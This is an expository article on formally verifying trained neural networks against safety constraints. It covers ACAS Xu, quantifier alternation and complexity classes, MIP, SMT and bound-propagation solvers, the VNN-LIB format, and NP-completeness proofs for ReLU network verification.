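# Verifying Learned Models Against Safety Constraints with Quantified Formulas, and Its Computational Complexity

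## What does it mean to ask whether a learned model can break a safety constraint?

Formal verification of a learned model uses mathematical proof to determine whether the model satisfies a stated condition, called a safety constraint or specification, on every input in a given set. Engineers translate the model and the constraint into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that either proves that the constraint always holds or produces an input on which it fails. The effort this takes depends heavily on the structure of the formula, above all on how "there exists" and "for all" alternate in it. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a way to measure that effort.

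A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in under 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of an early prototype of these networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A wrong advisory could send the aircraft toward the intruder and lead to a near mid-air collision (*On the Applicability of Safety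 Nets*, 2026).

### The constraint and its negation

Once training ends the weights stay put, so a network is simply a fixed function N from inputs to outputs. A safety constraint then consists of two sets, the allowed inputs A and the acceptable outputs B, and the model is safe when

*for all x in A, N(x) is in B.*

One of the constraints that Katz and colleagues checked requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Here A is a box in which the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and 0.2 to 0.4 radians (about 11 to 23 degrees) to the left of the nose, its heading is within 0.005 radians of directly opposite, the aircraft flies at 100 to 400 feet per second, and the intruder flies at no more than 400 feet per second. B contains every list of five scores in which "strong right" is the lowest. This constraint is stricter than a ban on turning toward the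 intruder, since it also excludes a weak right turn and flying straight on.

To deny that every input is fine is to assert that at least one is not. Logicians often build this into the notation: Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines "for all x" as an abbreviation of "there is no x for which not". So the model is unsafe exactly when

*there exists x in A such that N(x) is outside B.*

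This question is the violation query. For the aircraft, the query is whether the box contains an encounter in which some other advisory scores lower than "strong right". An x that makes the answer yes is a counterexample, or witness, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

Solvers check the violation query, so "satisfiable" means that some input violates the constraint, and "unsatisfiable" means that the constraint holds. Katz and colleagues got "unsatisfiable" for the strong-right constraint. Another constraint required a network whose previous advisory had been "weak left" to give either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again when the vertical separation was large. They found an input for which it gave neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this disagreement with the lookup table.

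The method does not require a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) applies it to the lookup table by combining the condition on the encounter, the system's decisions and the negation of the required advisory, then testing whether all three can hold at once.

This depends on someone being able to write down A and B. Bollig illustrates the difficulty with an image classifier for animals. Nobody can state mathematically which pictures show a dog, and if someone could, the network would hardly be needed. But one can state that small changes to a given picture should not change its label. The ACAS Xu constraints are easier to write down because the inputs are already physical quantities.

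### Testing and proof

Testing means drawing inputs from A, running the network on them and checking the outputs against B. A failed test provides a counterexample, which is as conclusive as any a solver could find. A passed test shows only that the network satisfies the constraint at that one input.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues object that this cannot rule out faults in a function defined on a continuum. A grid of 1.5 million points in five dimensions gives each input only about 17 values. Even if all the points lay in the small strong-right box, neighbouring values of distance would be about nine feet apart, and the network's behaviour between them would be untested. Random sampling does support a statistical claim: if 1.5 million independent draws all pass, the failure rate under that sampling distribution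 is below about two in a million, with 95 percent confidence. That may be enough for many purposes, but it helps little when an adversary chooses the input or when real encounters follow a different distribution from the simulated ones.

Directed search does better than random draws. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. But it can also miss violations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench, whose designers planted counterexamples that this kind of search has difficulty finding.

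That benchmark tests the verifiers. A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when a violation exists, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. A verifier can have either property without the other. For example, a program might compute, for each of the five scores, a range that certainly contains every value the network can produce on A. If the ranges show that "strong right" always wins, the program can safely report "safe". If they overlap, the cause may be a real violation or loose ranges, so the program has to report "unknown", which makes it sound but incomplete. A program that reports "safe" because it found no violation in an hour of searching is unsound.

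A procedure that has been proved sound can also have an unsound implementation. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but their program used floating-point numbers for speed, and they acknowledged that its safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The organisers penalised errors heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

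### Quantifiers and their order

"There exists" and "for all" are quantifiers. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form a block, and their order within it doesn't matter. The aircraft violation query has one block, "there exist a distance, a direction, a heading and two speeds". An alternation is a switch from one kind of quantifier to the other within a formula.

Some properties need an alternation. To require that a network can produce every possible output, Bollig writes "for all y there exists x with N(x) = y". Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, fits a wide range of properties into one schema:

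*Q₁ p in P, Q₂ x in A: Φ(N_p, x).*

Each Q stands for "there exists" or "for all", x is an input, and Φ is a condition on the network's values. The symbol p stands for a perturbation, such as a pattern an attacker adds to every input. Two quantifiers of the same kind merge into one block, but if they differ, their order changes the meaning.

In the aircraft's case, the least one would hope for is that for every encounter there exists an advisory that avoids a collision. Swapping the quantifiers gives a much stronger statement, that there exists a single advisory that avoids a collision in every encounter. If that were true, ACAS Xu would be unnecessary, because the aircraft could give the same response every time.

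For example, let x range over [0, 1] and p over [−1, 0], and take the condition |x + p| ≤ 1/4.

- "For all x there exists p" is true. Choose p = −x, and the sum is zero.
- "There exists p such that for all x" is false. The case x = 0 requires p ≥ −1/4, the case x = 1 requires p ≤ −3/4, and no number meets both requirements. The best compromise, p = −1/2, works only for x between 1/4 and 3/4.

In the true statement, p may depend on x, while in the false one the same p must work for every x. A p that works for every x also works for each x separately, so "there exists p such that for all x" implies "for all x there exists p", but the converse does not hold in general. Negating a statement flips every quantifier and keeps their order, so the negation of "there exists p such that for all x the condition holds" is "for all p there exists x such that the condition fails".

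Alternation also changes how a witness is checked. For the violation query, running the network once is enough. For "there exists p such that for all x", checking a proposed p requires showing that it works for all x, which is itself a safety question.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources they require. They usually treat an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

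**NP** contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with each other. A list of their names proves that it does, and a computer can check the list by looking up 44,850 pairs. But no known algorithm for finding such a list does much better than trying all the groups. The violation query has the same form, with the counterexample as the proof.

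**co-NP** contains the problems whose no-answers have short proofs. One example is "Does every group of 300 users include two who are not friends?", where a group of 300 mutual friends proves the answer is no. Another is "Is this network safe?" A single counterexample proves that a network is unsafe, but nobody knows a method of proving safety that gives a short proof for every safe network.

A **reduction** is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, swapping "friend" and "stranger" in the data turns a search for 300 mutual strangers into a search for 300 mutual friends. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. The friends problem is NP-complete, and so are deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours and deciding whether a tour of given cities can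 stay under a given length. A fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues proved that the violation query is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU nodes, which compute max(0, z). Whether P equals NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a November 2026 proof of an algebraic analogue, which does not settle the original question.

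An **oracle** is an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a given kind in one step. With an oracle for the friends problem, one could find the size of the largest circle of mutual friends on Facebook by asking whether a circle of 300 exists, then one of 301, and so on until the answer is no.

The **polynomial hierarchy** builds on NP and co-NP by adding such oracles, with one level for each added alternation. Its second level contains Σ₂ᴾ, for questions of the form "there exists, for all", and Π₂ᴾ, for the reverse order. An example of a Σ₂ᴾ question is whether there is a one-page rulebook that gives every applicant the same decision as an office's current, much longer one. Even checking a proposed page takes an NP oracle, to determine whether any applicant would get a different decision. Most theorists believe that all the levels are distinct, though nobody has proved it. If two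 neighbouring levels were equal, every higher level would equal them too, which is called a collapse of the hierarchy.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. Two of its complete problems are Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and deciding whether a formula over true/false variables is true when its quantifiers can alternate any number of times.

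**∃ℝ**, the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems no harder than deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) compares it to NP, with solutions made of real numbers instead of zeros and ones. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) gives the everyday example of finding the smallest number of guards who can watch every spot in an art gallery. The guards may stand anywhere, so their coordinates could be arbitrary real numbers, and a list of their positions is not necessarily a short proof. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, but its relationship to the polynomial hierarchy is unknown.

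### What worst-case complexity predicts

These classes describe how hard a problem's hardest instances become as the instances grow. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm settles every violation query in polynomial time, but this doesn't determine how long one query on one network will take. Fortnow notes in a Computational Complexity post that solvers could handle the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithm could still be too slow to use.

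The ACAS Xu networks show that solvers can settle individual cases of an NP-complete problem, even large ones. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes, and each node is either active or outputs zero, so a naive solver might face 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved the strong-right constraint after 58,914 case splits, in a little under five and a half hours. Their solver timed out on another network of the same size, with a constraint covering every direction and heading. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 constraints and found violations of the other 47.

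The classes are a better guide to which methods carry over from one problem to another. If a problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, no polynomial-time translation turns it into a single ReLU violation query unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Faster solvers for violation queries may still help as subroutines, but another method has to handle the extra quantifier.

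## How is a trained network turned into a formula?

Each node in a trained network multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, sums the results, adds its bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU. A formula for the network has a variable for each input and each node's output, and a condition that relates each output to the values from the previous layer.

Bollig gives a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two numbers and returns the larger one:

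*y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).*

The last two terms add up to x₂, whatever its sign, and the first term adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, if any, so y is the larger of the two inputs. Suppose that x₁ ranges from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 2, and that the safety constraint requires y to be at most 2.1. The constraint holds because neither input exceeds 2, but a solver has to establish this from the weights alone.

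### From weights to constraints

Write zᵢ for the argument of the i-th ReLU and hᵢ for its output, the hidden activation. The violation query asks whether there exist x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, z₃, h₁, h₂, h₃ and y that meet all of these conditions:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2
- z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = x₂ and z₃ = −x₂
- for each i, either zᵢ ≤ 0 and hᵢ = 0, or zᵢ > 0 and hᵢ = zᵢ
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃
- y > 2.1

The first line describes the allowed inputs, the next three describe the network, and the last negates the constraint. Each ReLU node contributes one linear equation and one condition with two cases.

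Bollig's *neural network logic* generalizes this. It starts from real addition, a logic over the real numbers with addition, comparison, multiplication by constants, "not", "or" and "there exists". It adds statements of the form N(x) = y, meaning that network N returns y on input x. Bollig then shows how to replace each such statement with conditions like those above, one layer at a time. The formula for the early layers and the formula for the next layer share the values w that pass between them, and "there exist w" joins the two. Real addition doesn't allow multiplying two variables, but the translation only multiplies variables by weights, which are constants. Since an algorithm can decide whether any sentence of real addition is true, it can also decide every property of ReLU networks that neural network logic can express.

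Wurm shows that the formula's size grows only in proportion to the network's. For an ACAS Xu network, the formula has 610 variables: five inputs, 300 arguments, 300 hidden activations and five scores. The roughly 13,000 weights and biases appear as constants.

Other piecewise linear activations work the same way, with one case for each linear piece. The convolutional layers common in image networks can also be encoded this way, since they are linear maps with most weights set to zero. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for verifying convolutional networks, builds on the same ReLU encoding.

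### Why the extra variables add no alternation

The variables z and h need quantifiers too. In the violation query they simply lengthen the "there exist" block. The safety constraint itself begins with "for all x", so Bollig's translation seems to produce "for all x there exist z and h", which has an alternation. But the input determines every value in the network, so for each x exactly one choice of z and h fits. That makes these two statements equivalent:

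- For all x there exist z and h that fit the network at x and satisfy the constraint.
- For all x, z and h, if z and h fit the network at x, they satisfy the constraint.

The second has a single quantifier block. Wurm uses this equivalence to put the node variables into whichever block suits the property, so a deeper network never adds a quantifier alternation.

The argument depends on exactly one value fitting. Suppose a formula required only that a node's value h lie between 0 and 1. Then "some fitting h is at most 1/2" would be true and "every fitting h is at most 1/2" would be false, so the choice of quantifier would matter.

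When a property has two quantifier blocks, such as "there exists p such that for all x", the hidden activations usually depend on both p and x, so they belong in the inner block with x. Placing them in the outer block with p would require the same activations to fit every input.

### Binary variables and linear relaxation

A mixed-integer program consists of linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. To represent the two cases of a ReLU, each ReLU has a binary variable a, which is 1 if the node is active and 0 if it outputs zero.

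The encoding also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the ReLU's argument. In the example, the input ranges put z₁ between −2 and 1, z₂ between 0 and 2, and z₃ between −2 and 0. The second ReLU therefore always outputs its argument, and the third always outputs zero. Only the first can do either, depending on the input, and the network's output simplifies to y = h₁ + x₂.

For an undecided ReLU, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) uses four inequalities:

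*h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).*

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. In each case the other two hold anyway, which is why l and u have to be valid bounds.

Whole-number variables make the problem hard. Letting *a* take any value between 0 and 1 gives a linear program, called the *linear relaxation*, which solvers handle much faster. The relaxation allows every behavior of the network and some it can't produce, so an upper bound on the relaxed output is also an upper bound on the real one.

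In the example, l = −2 and u = 1, so the last two inequalities become h₁ ≤ a and h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2 − 2a. Adding twice the first to the second eliminates a and leaves

*h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/3.*

Together with h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ z₁, this confines the pair (z₁, h₁) to a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU over this range. The output then satisfies

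*y = h₁ + x₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3 + x₂ = (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)/3 ≤ 7/3.*

This is about 2.33, above the limit of 2.1, so the relaxation doesn't show whether the constraint holds. The relaxation reaches 7/3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with a = 1/3 and h₁ = 1/3, as if the node were one-third active. At that input, the real network has h₁ = 0 and returns 2.

The quality of the relaxation depends heavily on l and u, as *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) points out. If z₁ were known only to lie between −10 and 10, the same calculation would give a bound of 6.5 instead of 7/3.

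The triangle also treats z₁ as a single number, although z₁ is the difference of two inputs with known ranges. Using those ranges, one can add the inequality h₁ ≤ 1 − x₂/2. It holds when the ReLU outputs zero, because x₂ is at most 2, and when the ReLU is active, because then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. The new bound is y ≤ 1 + x₂/2 ≤ 2, which proves the constraint without deciding whether the ReLU is active.

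Such an inequality is called a *cutting plane* because it cuts off points that the relaxation allows but the network cannot reach. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) derives a complete set of them for a single ReLU node, which leaves the relaxed problem with no fractional corners. The set is exponentially large, so in practice a solver adds only the inequalities that its current solution violates. Even a complete set for each node does not make the relaxation of a whole network exact, because the nodes also constrain one another.

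### Branch and bound

Instead of tightening the relaxation, a solver can split the undecided ReLU into its two cases.

- **Active:** x₁ ≥ x₂ and h₁ = x₁ − x₂, so y = x₁, which is at most 1.
- **Inactive:** x₁ ≤ x₂ and h₁ = 0, so y = x₂, which is at most 2.

Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, and the inactive case reaches 2. The true maximum is therefore 2, and the constraint y ≤ 2.1 holds.

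If the limit is lowered to 1.5, the active case still cannot violate it, because y is at most 1 there. In the inactive case, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 is a counterexample, because it gives ReLU(−1) + ReLU(2) − ReLU(−2) = 2. A solver could have found this counterexample before splitting, by running the real network at the input where the relaxation reached 7/3. With the limit at 2.1, the same test finds no violation.

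*Branch and bound* repeats these steps on larger networks. It computes an upper bound for a region, discards the region if the bound rules out a violation, and otherwise splits it and does the same for each part. Each split settles one ReLU and often narrows the ranges of later ones. In the worst case, the number of regions still doubles with every undecided ReLU.

A solver can split the inputs instead. Splitting the range of x₂ at 1 also proves the example. For x₂ between 1 and 2, the first ReLU always outputs zero and y is at most 2. For x₂ between 0 and 1, z₁ lies between −1 and 1, and the relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2. Input splitting works much better for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, than for an image with thousands of pixels. When the solver Marabou divides a query among several processors, it splits the inputs by default only if there are at most ten of them (Wu, Isac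 and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*).

Solving a linear program for every region takes time, so the CROWN family of methods uses *bound propagation* instead. For each undecided ReLU, CROWN draws one straight line above the graph and one below it. It then substitutes these lines layer by layer, working backward from the output, until it has a linear expression in the inputs alone. The maximum of this expression over a box is easy to find by setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative. The calculation that gave 7/3 is an example, with (z₁ + 2)/3 as the upper line. On a large network, most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

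Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, builds on this. The α refers to the lower lines. Any line h = αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, and the solver adjusts the slopes to get the best final bound. The β brings in the conditions that come from splitting. In the active case above, for instance, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The largest x₂ in the box is 2, but for every β ≥ 0

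*x₂ ≤ x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂),*

and β = 1 turns the right-hand side into x₁, which is at most 1. The solver searches for good values of β by the same kind of gradient method that it uses for the slopes. It also adds cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

### Simplex-based search

Reluplex and Marabou come from a different tradition, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). One part of a standard SMT solver chooses a case for each "or" in the formula, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold at once. The check usually uses the simplex method, which starts from trial values and repairs violated constraints one by one. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that every ReLU is an "or", so the solver may run simplex once for each of exponentially many combinations of cases.

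Reluplex puts off these choices. Katz and colleagues extended simplex so that z and h can temporarily disagree, just as ordinary simplex lets variables temporarily leave their bounds. The query with limit 1.5 shows how this works:

1. All variables start at 0. This satisfies every equation and every ReLU, but y is too low.
2. The solver raises y to an allowed value, say 1.6. To keep the equation for y true, it raises h₂ to 1.6 as well.
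3. Now h₂ is 1.6 while z₂ is still 0, so the second ReLU condition fails. The solver raises z₂ to 1.6, which also raises x₂ to 1.6 and moves z₁ and z₃ to −1.6.
4. The first and third ReLUs output zero for negative arguments, and h₁ and h₃ are already 0. Every condition holds.

The counterexample is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1.6, and the solver never had to split a ReLU.

Some ReLUs keep failing after each repair. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split a ReLU only after five attempts to fix it. Their solver also tightened bounds as it ran, which often made splits unnecessary. In the query with limit 2.1, a violation needs h₁ + x₂ > 2.1. Since x₂ is at most 2, h₁ must exceed 0.1, so the first ReLU must be active. But then y = x₁ ≤ 1, a contradiction. Here the solver uses the negated constraint to decide a ReLU that the input ranges alone left open. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found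 that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the rest.

The solver can use a contradiction to avoid work elsewhere in the search. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that depends only on the first five, it can undo the last three at once. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning, and NeuralSAT, another tool in the 2026 competition, combines it with bounds on the network's values.

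Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex and has since added techniques from the other methods. At each stage of the search, version 2.0 runs CROWN-style bound propagation and passes the improved bounds to simplex. By default, it replaces the Reluplex repair steps with DeepSoI, a procedure that adds up how far all the ReLU conditions are from holding and searches for values that bring the total to zero. It can also pass the whole query to a mixed-integer solver.

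Wu and colleagues also made splitting faster. For each ReLU, Marabou introduces the variable s = h − z at the start, with s ≥ 0. It can then make the node active by setting the upper bound of s to 0, or inactive by setting the upper bound of h to 0. Neither choice adds an equation, so simplex can keep its existing table of equations. This more than halved the running time of Marabou's simplex engine.

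Marabou can also record why a query is unsatisfiable. It produces a tree that branches at every split and gives a combination of contradictory linear constraints at each leaf. For the example with limit 2.1, two leaves are enough. One has y = x₁ ≤ 1 and the other has y = x₂ ≤ 2, and both contradict y > 2.1. A separate program can check the tree without repeating the search. However, the tree may be exponentially large, so it is not a short proof that would put safety in NP.

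### Networks with low-precision numbers

All the encodings so far treat the network's values as exact real numbers. Devices with limited memory or power often run *quantized* networks, which use whole numbers of only a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes how a node in such a network computes its output. The node takes the usual weighted sum, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. For example, if the node divides by 2 and N = 2, a sum of 5 becomes 2, a sum of 9 becomes 3, and a sum of −3 becomes 0.

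Rounding turns the ReLU's graph into a staircase. The real-valued ReLU has two straight pieces, while an 8-bit output has 256 levels. Each step can still be written as a linear condition, but methods based on linear programming become extremely inefficient. Using a relaxation that ignores the steps doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it could miss a violation that rounding causes.

Solvers therefore use a *bit-vector* formula, which represents each number as a string of bits and describes addition, multiplication, shifting and comparison as a processor performs them. A solver can reduce these operations to true/false variables and search for a satisfying assignment. Networks with 1-bit values are simple enough to write directly as a formula over true/false variables for a SAT solver. The query still has the form "there exist an input and hidden activations", but each variable now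 has finitely many possible values. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verification against bit-vector constraints can nevertheless be much harder in the worst case.

Bounds help here too. If a value never exceeds 5, three bits are enough to store it, even if the network uses eight. Henzinger and colleagues compute such bounds before building the formula, shorten the bit strings to match, and remove any variable whose value the bounds already fix.

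### The VNN-LIB format

Few users write out the node conditions themselves. They give the solver a file with the network, normally in the ONNX format, and a short query in a language called VNN-LIB. The solver then builds whichever encoding it uses. In version 2 of VNN-LIB, the example becomes the following, after an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network maximum
  (declare-input X real [2])
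  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 2.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.1))
```

The last line requires a violation. For ACAS Xu's strong-right constraint, the corresponding line would use "or" to list the four other advisories that could have the lowest score.

Version 1 of VNN-LIB was a subset of SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers, and covered linear constraints without quantifiers (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). It could refer to only one network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems. Version 1 had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It also could not state whether the numbers were real or floating-point, and it did not precisely define what a query meant.

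Version 2 fixes these problems and also allows queries about several networks, networks with several inputs and outputs, and the values of hidden nodes. A query can declare that two networks are identical, which is useful for comparing a network's outputs on two related inputs. It can also declare that they have the same structure but different weights, as after retraining. Previously, users had to merge the networks into one file, so the solver checked a different file from the one they deployed and could not easily share bounds between copies.

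Each variable now has a number type. The type "real" in the example explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding, even though the deployed network will use floating-point arithmetic. A query with a type such as "float32" is about the rounded computation instead. Defining that computation is difficult because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore specify what VNN-LIB requires from a network format and leave the details to be defined for each version of ONNX. They checked their definitions for consistency in Agda, a proof assistant.

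Version 2 has been adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition included version 2 queries, and that four in the extended track had queries only in that version.

Version 2 still only lets users ask whether there exist inputs for which all the assertions hold, and the assertions cannot contain quantifiers. Users therefore cannot directly ask whether there exists a p that works for all x, although they can ask whether two runs of a network ever disagree, because both inputs are existentially quantified.

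## How hard is the question with a single quantifier?

A VNN-LIB query has one block of "there exists" quantifiers and asks whether some input violates the safety constraints. For ReLU networks with rational weights and linear constraints, deciding such a query is NP-complete, so deciding whether a network is safe is co-NP-complete. The query is in NP because every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, which can be checked in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because a known NP-complete problem reduces to it.

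### Membership in NP

A counterexample is the obvious short proof that a network is unsafe. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no reason why an unsafe network must have a counterexample with few enough digits to write down in polynomial time.

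Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per ReLU node, or 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network. The pattern determines which of the two linear cases applies at each node, so every condition on the network is linear. If the constraint can fail in several ways, as when any of four other advisories could have the lowest score, they also guess which way it fails. They then use a single linear program to look for an input that fits the pattern and breaks the constraint by as much as possible, up to 1. A violation matching the guess exists exactly when this margin is above zero, and solving a linear program takes polynomial time.

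The earlier network returns the larger of two inputs. With the limit at 1.5, a correct guess is that only the second ReLU is active. The program then maximizes x₂ − 1.5 and finds a margin of 0.5.

The linear program also fills the gap in the 2017 argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose numbers are polynomially long. Every unsafe ReLU network therefore has a polynomially long counterexample, so guessing the input works.

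### Hardness: from a logical formula to a network

The other half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a true/false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example, here with the variables renamed:

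*(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).*

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has three kinds of parts, which complexity theorists call gadgets:

- **Literals.** The variable a is represented by the input a, and "not a" by 1 − a.
- **Clauses.** Each clause has a node ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals. For inputs of 0 and 1, the node outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
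- **"This input is 0 or 1."** Two nodes compute ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2), the distance between a and 1/2. For a between 0 and 1, this distance reaches 1/2 only at the two ends.

The output y is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause nodes. For the example, this gives

*y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| + |d − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + c − b − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d).*

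With four variables, the distances add up to at most 2, and the clause nodes can only lower the total. So y reaches 2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Some inputs to try:

| a, b, c, d | Sum of distances | Sum of clause nodes | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 (second clause is false) | 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1, 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

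The last row satisfies the formula. In the second row, moving b halfway toward "true" halves the penalty for the false clause, but it also reduces b's distance from 1/2 by the same amount.

Now let the safety constraint be that y stays below n/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1, where n is the number of variables. An input violates this constraint exactly when it encodes a satisfying assignment. The network needs only two ReLU nodes per variable and one per clause, or 11 in the example, so a fast algorithm for violation queries would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

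The theorem was correct, but the 2017 proof used a flawed test for whether an input is 0 or 1. For a small number ε, Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), and claimed that for x between 0 and 1 the result is at most ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it is at most ε for every x in that range. At x = 1/2, for instance, both terms are zero. Setting every input to 1/2 therefore passes the test, and it makes the literals of each clause add up to 3/2, which counts as true, so the reduction would class every formula as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues repaired the test in an extended version of their paper, but Sälzer and Lange report that this version still lacks a bound on the length of counterexamples.

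Wurm gives a different network, with two hidden layers and no separate test for 0 and 1. It stretches and clips the literals so that a variable and its negation can never both be positive. When all inputs are 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. For any other input, the output is at most the number of clauses that become true when each value is rounded to 0 or 1, so intermediate values can't produce a larger output than 0s and 1s can.

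### Restrictions on the network

The problem is hard because of the ReLU nodes. If every node computes the identity function, the network is a single linear map, and we can answer the query by solving one linear program. With k ReLU nodes, there are 2ᵏ activation patterns and one linear program for each. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is solvable in polynomial time whenever the number of ReLU nodes is below a fixed bound.

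The problem remains NP-hard even when the network has one hidden layer and one output, and the constraint only limits individual inputs and the output. Sälzer and Lange designed the 3-SAT network above to show this. They also proved hardness for networks in which each ReLU node has only one incoming connection with a nonzero weight, as long as identity nodes can combine the results.

Simple weights don't help either. Sälzer and Lange take any two positive rational numbers c and d and allow only the values −c, 0 and d as weights and biases. To encode a formula with so few values, they represent "true" by 1/c and "false" by −d/c². The gadget

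*d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx)*

is zero at exactly these two values of x. With c = d = 1, the result covers networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Their construction has eight layers, so it doesn't show that networks with both one hidden layer and three weight values are hard.

A deep network can be hard to verify even with a single input. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) states this for networks with one input and one output, a result used there to study models that add up several such networks. The published proof is flawed because it maps an interval exactly onto the set of all strings of zeros and ones, which no continuous function can do. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that avoids this flaw.

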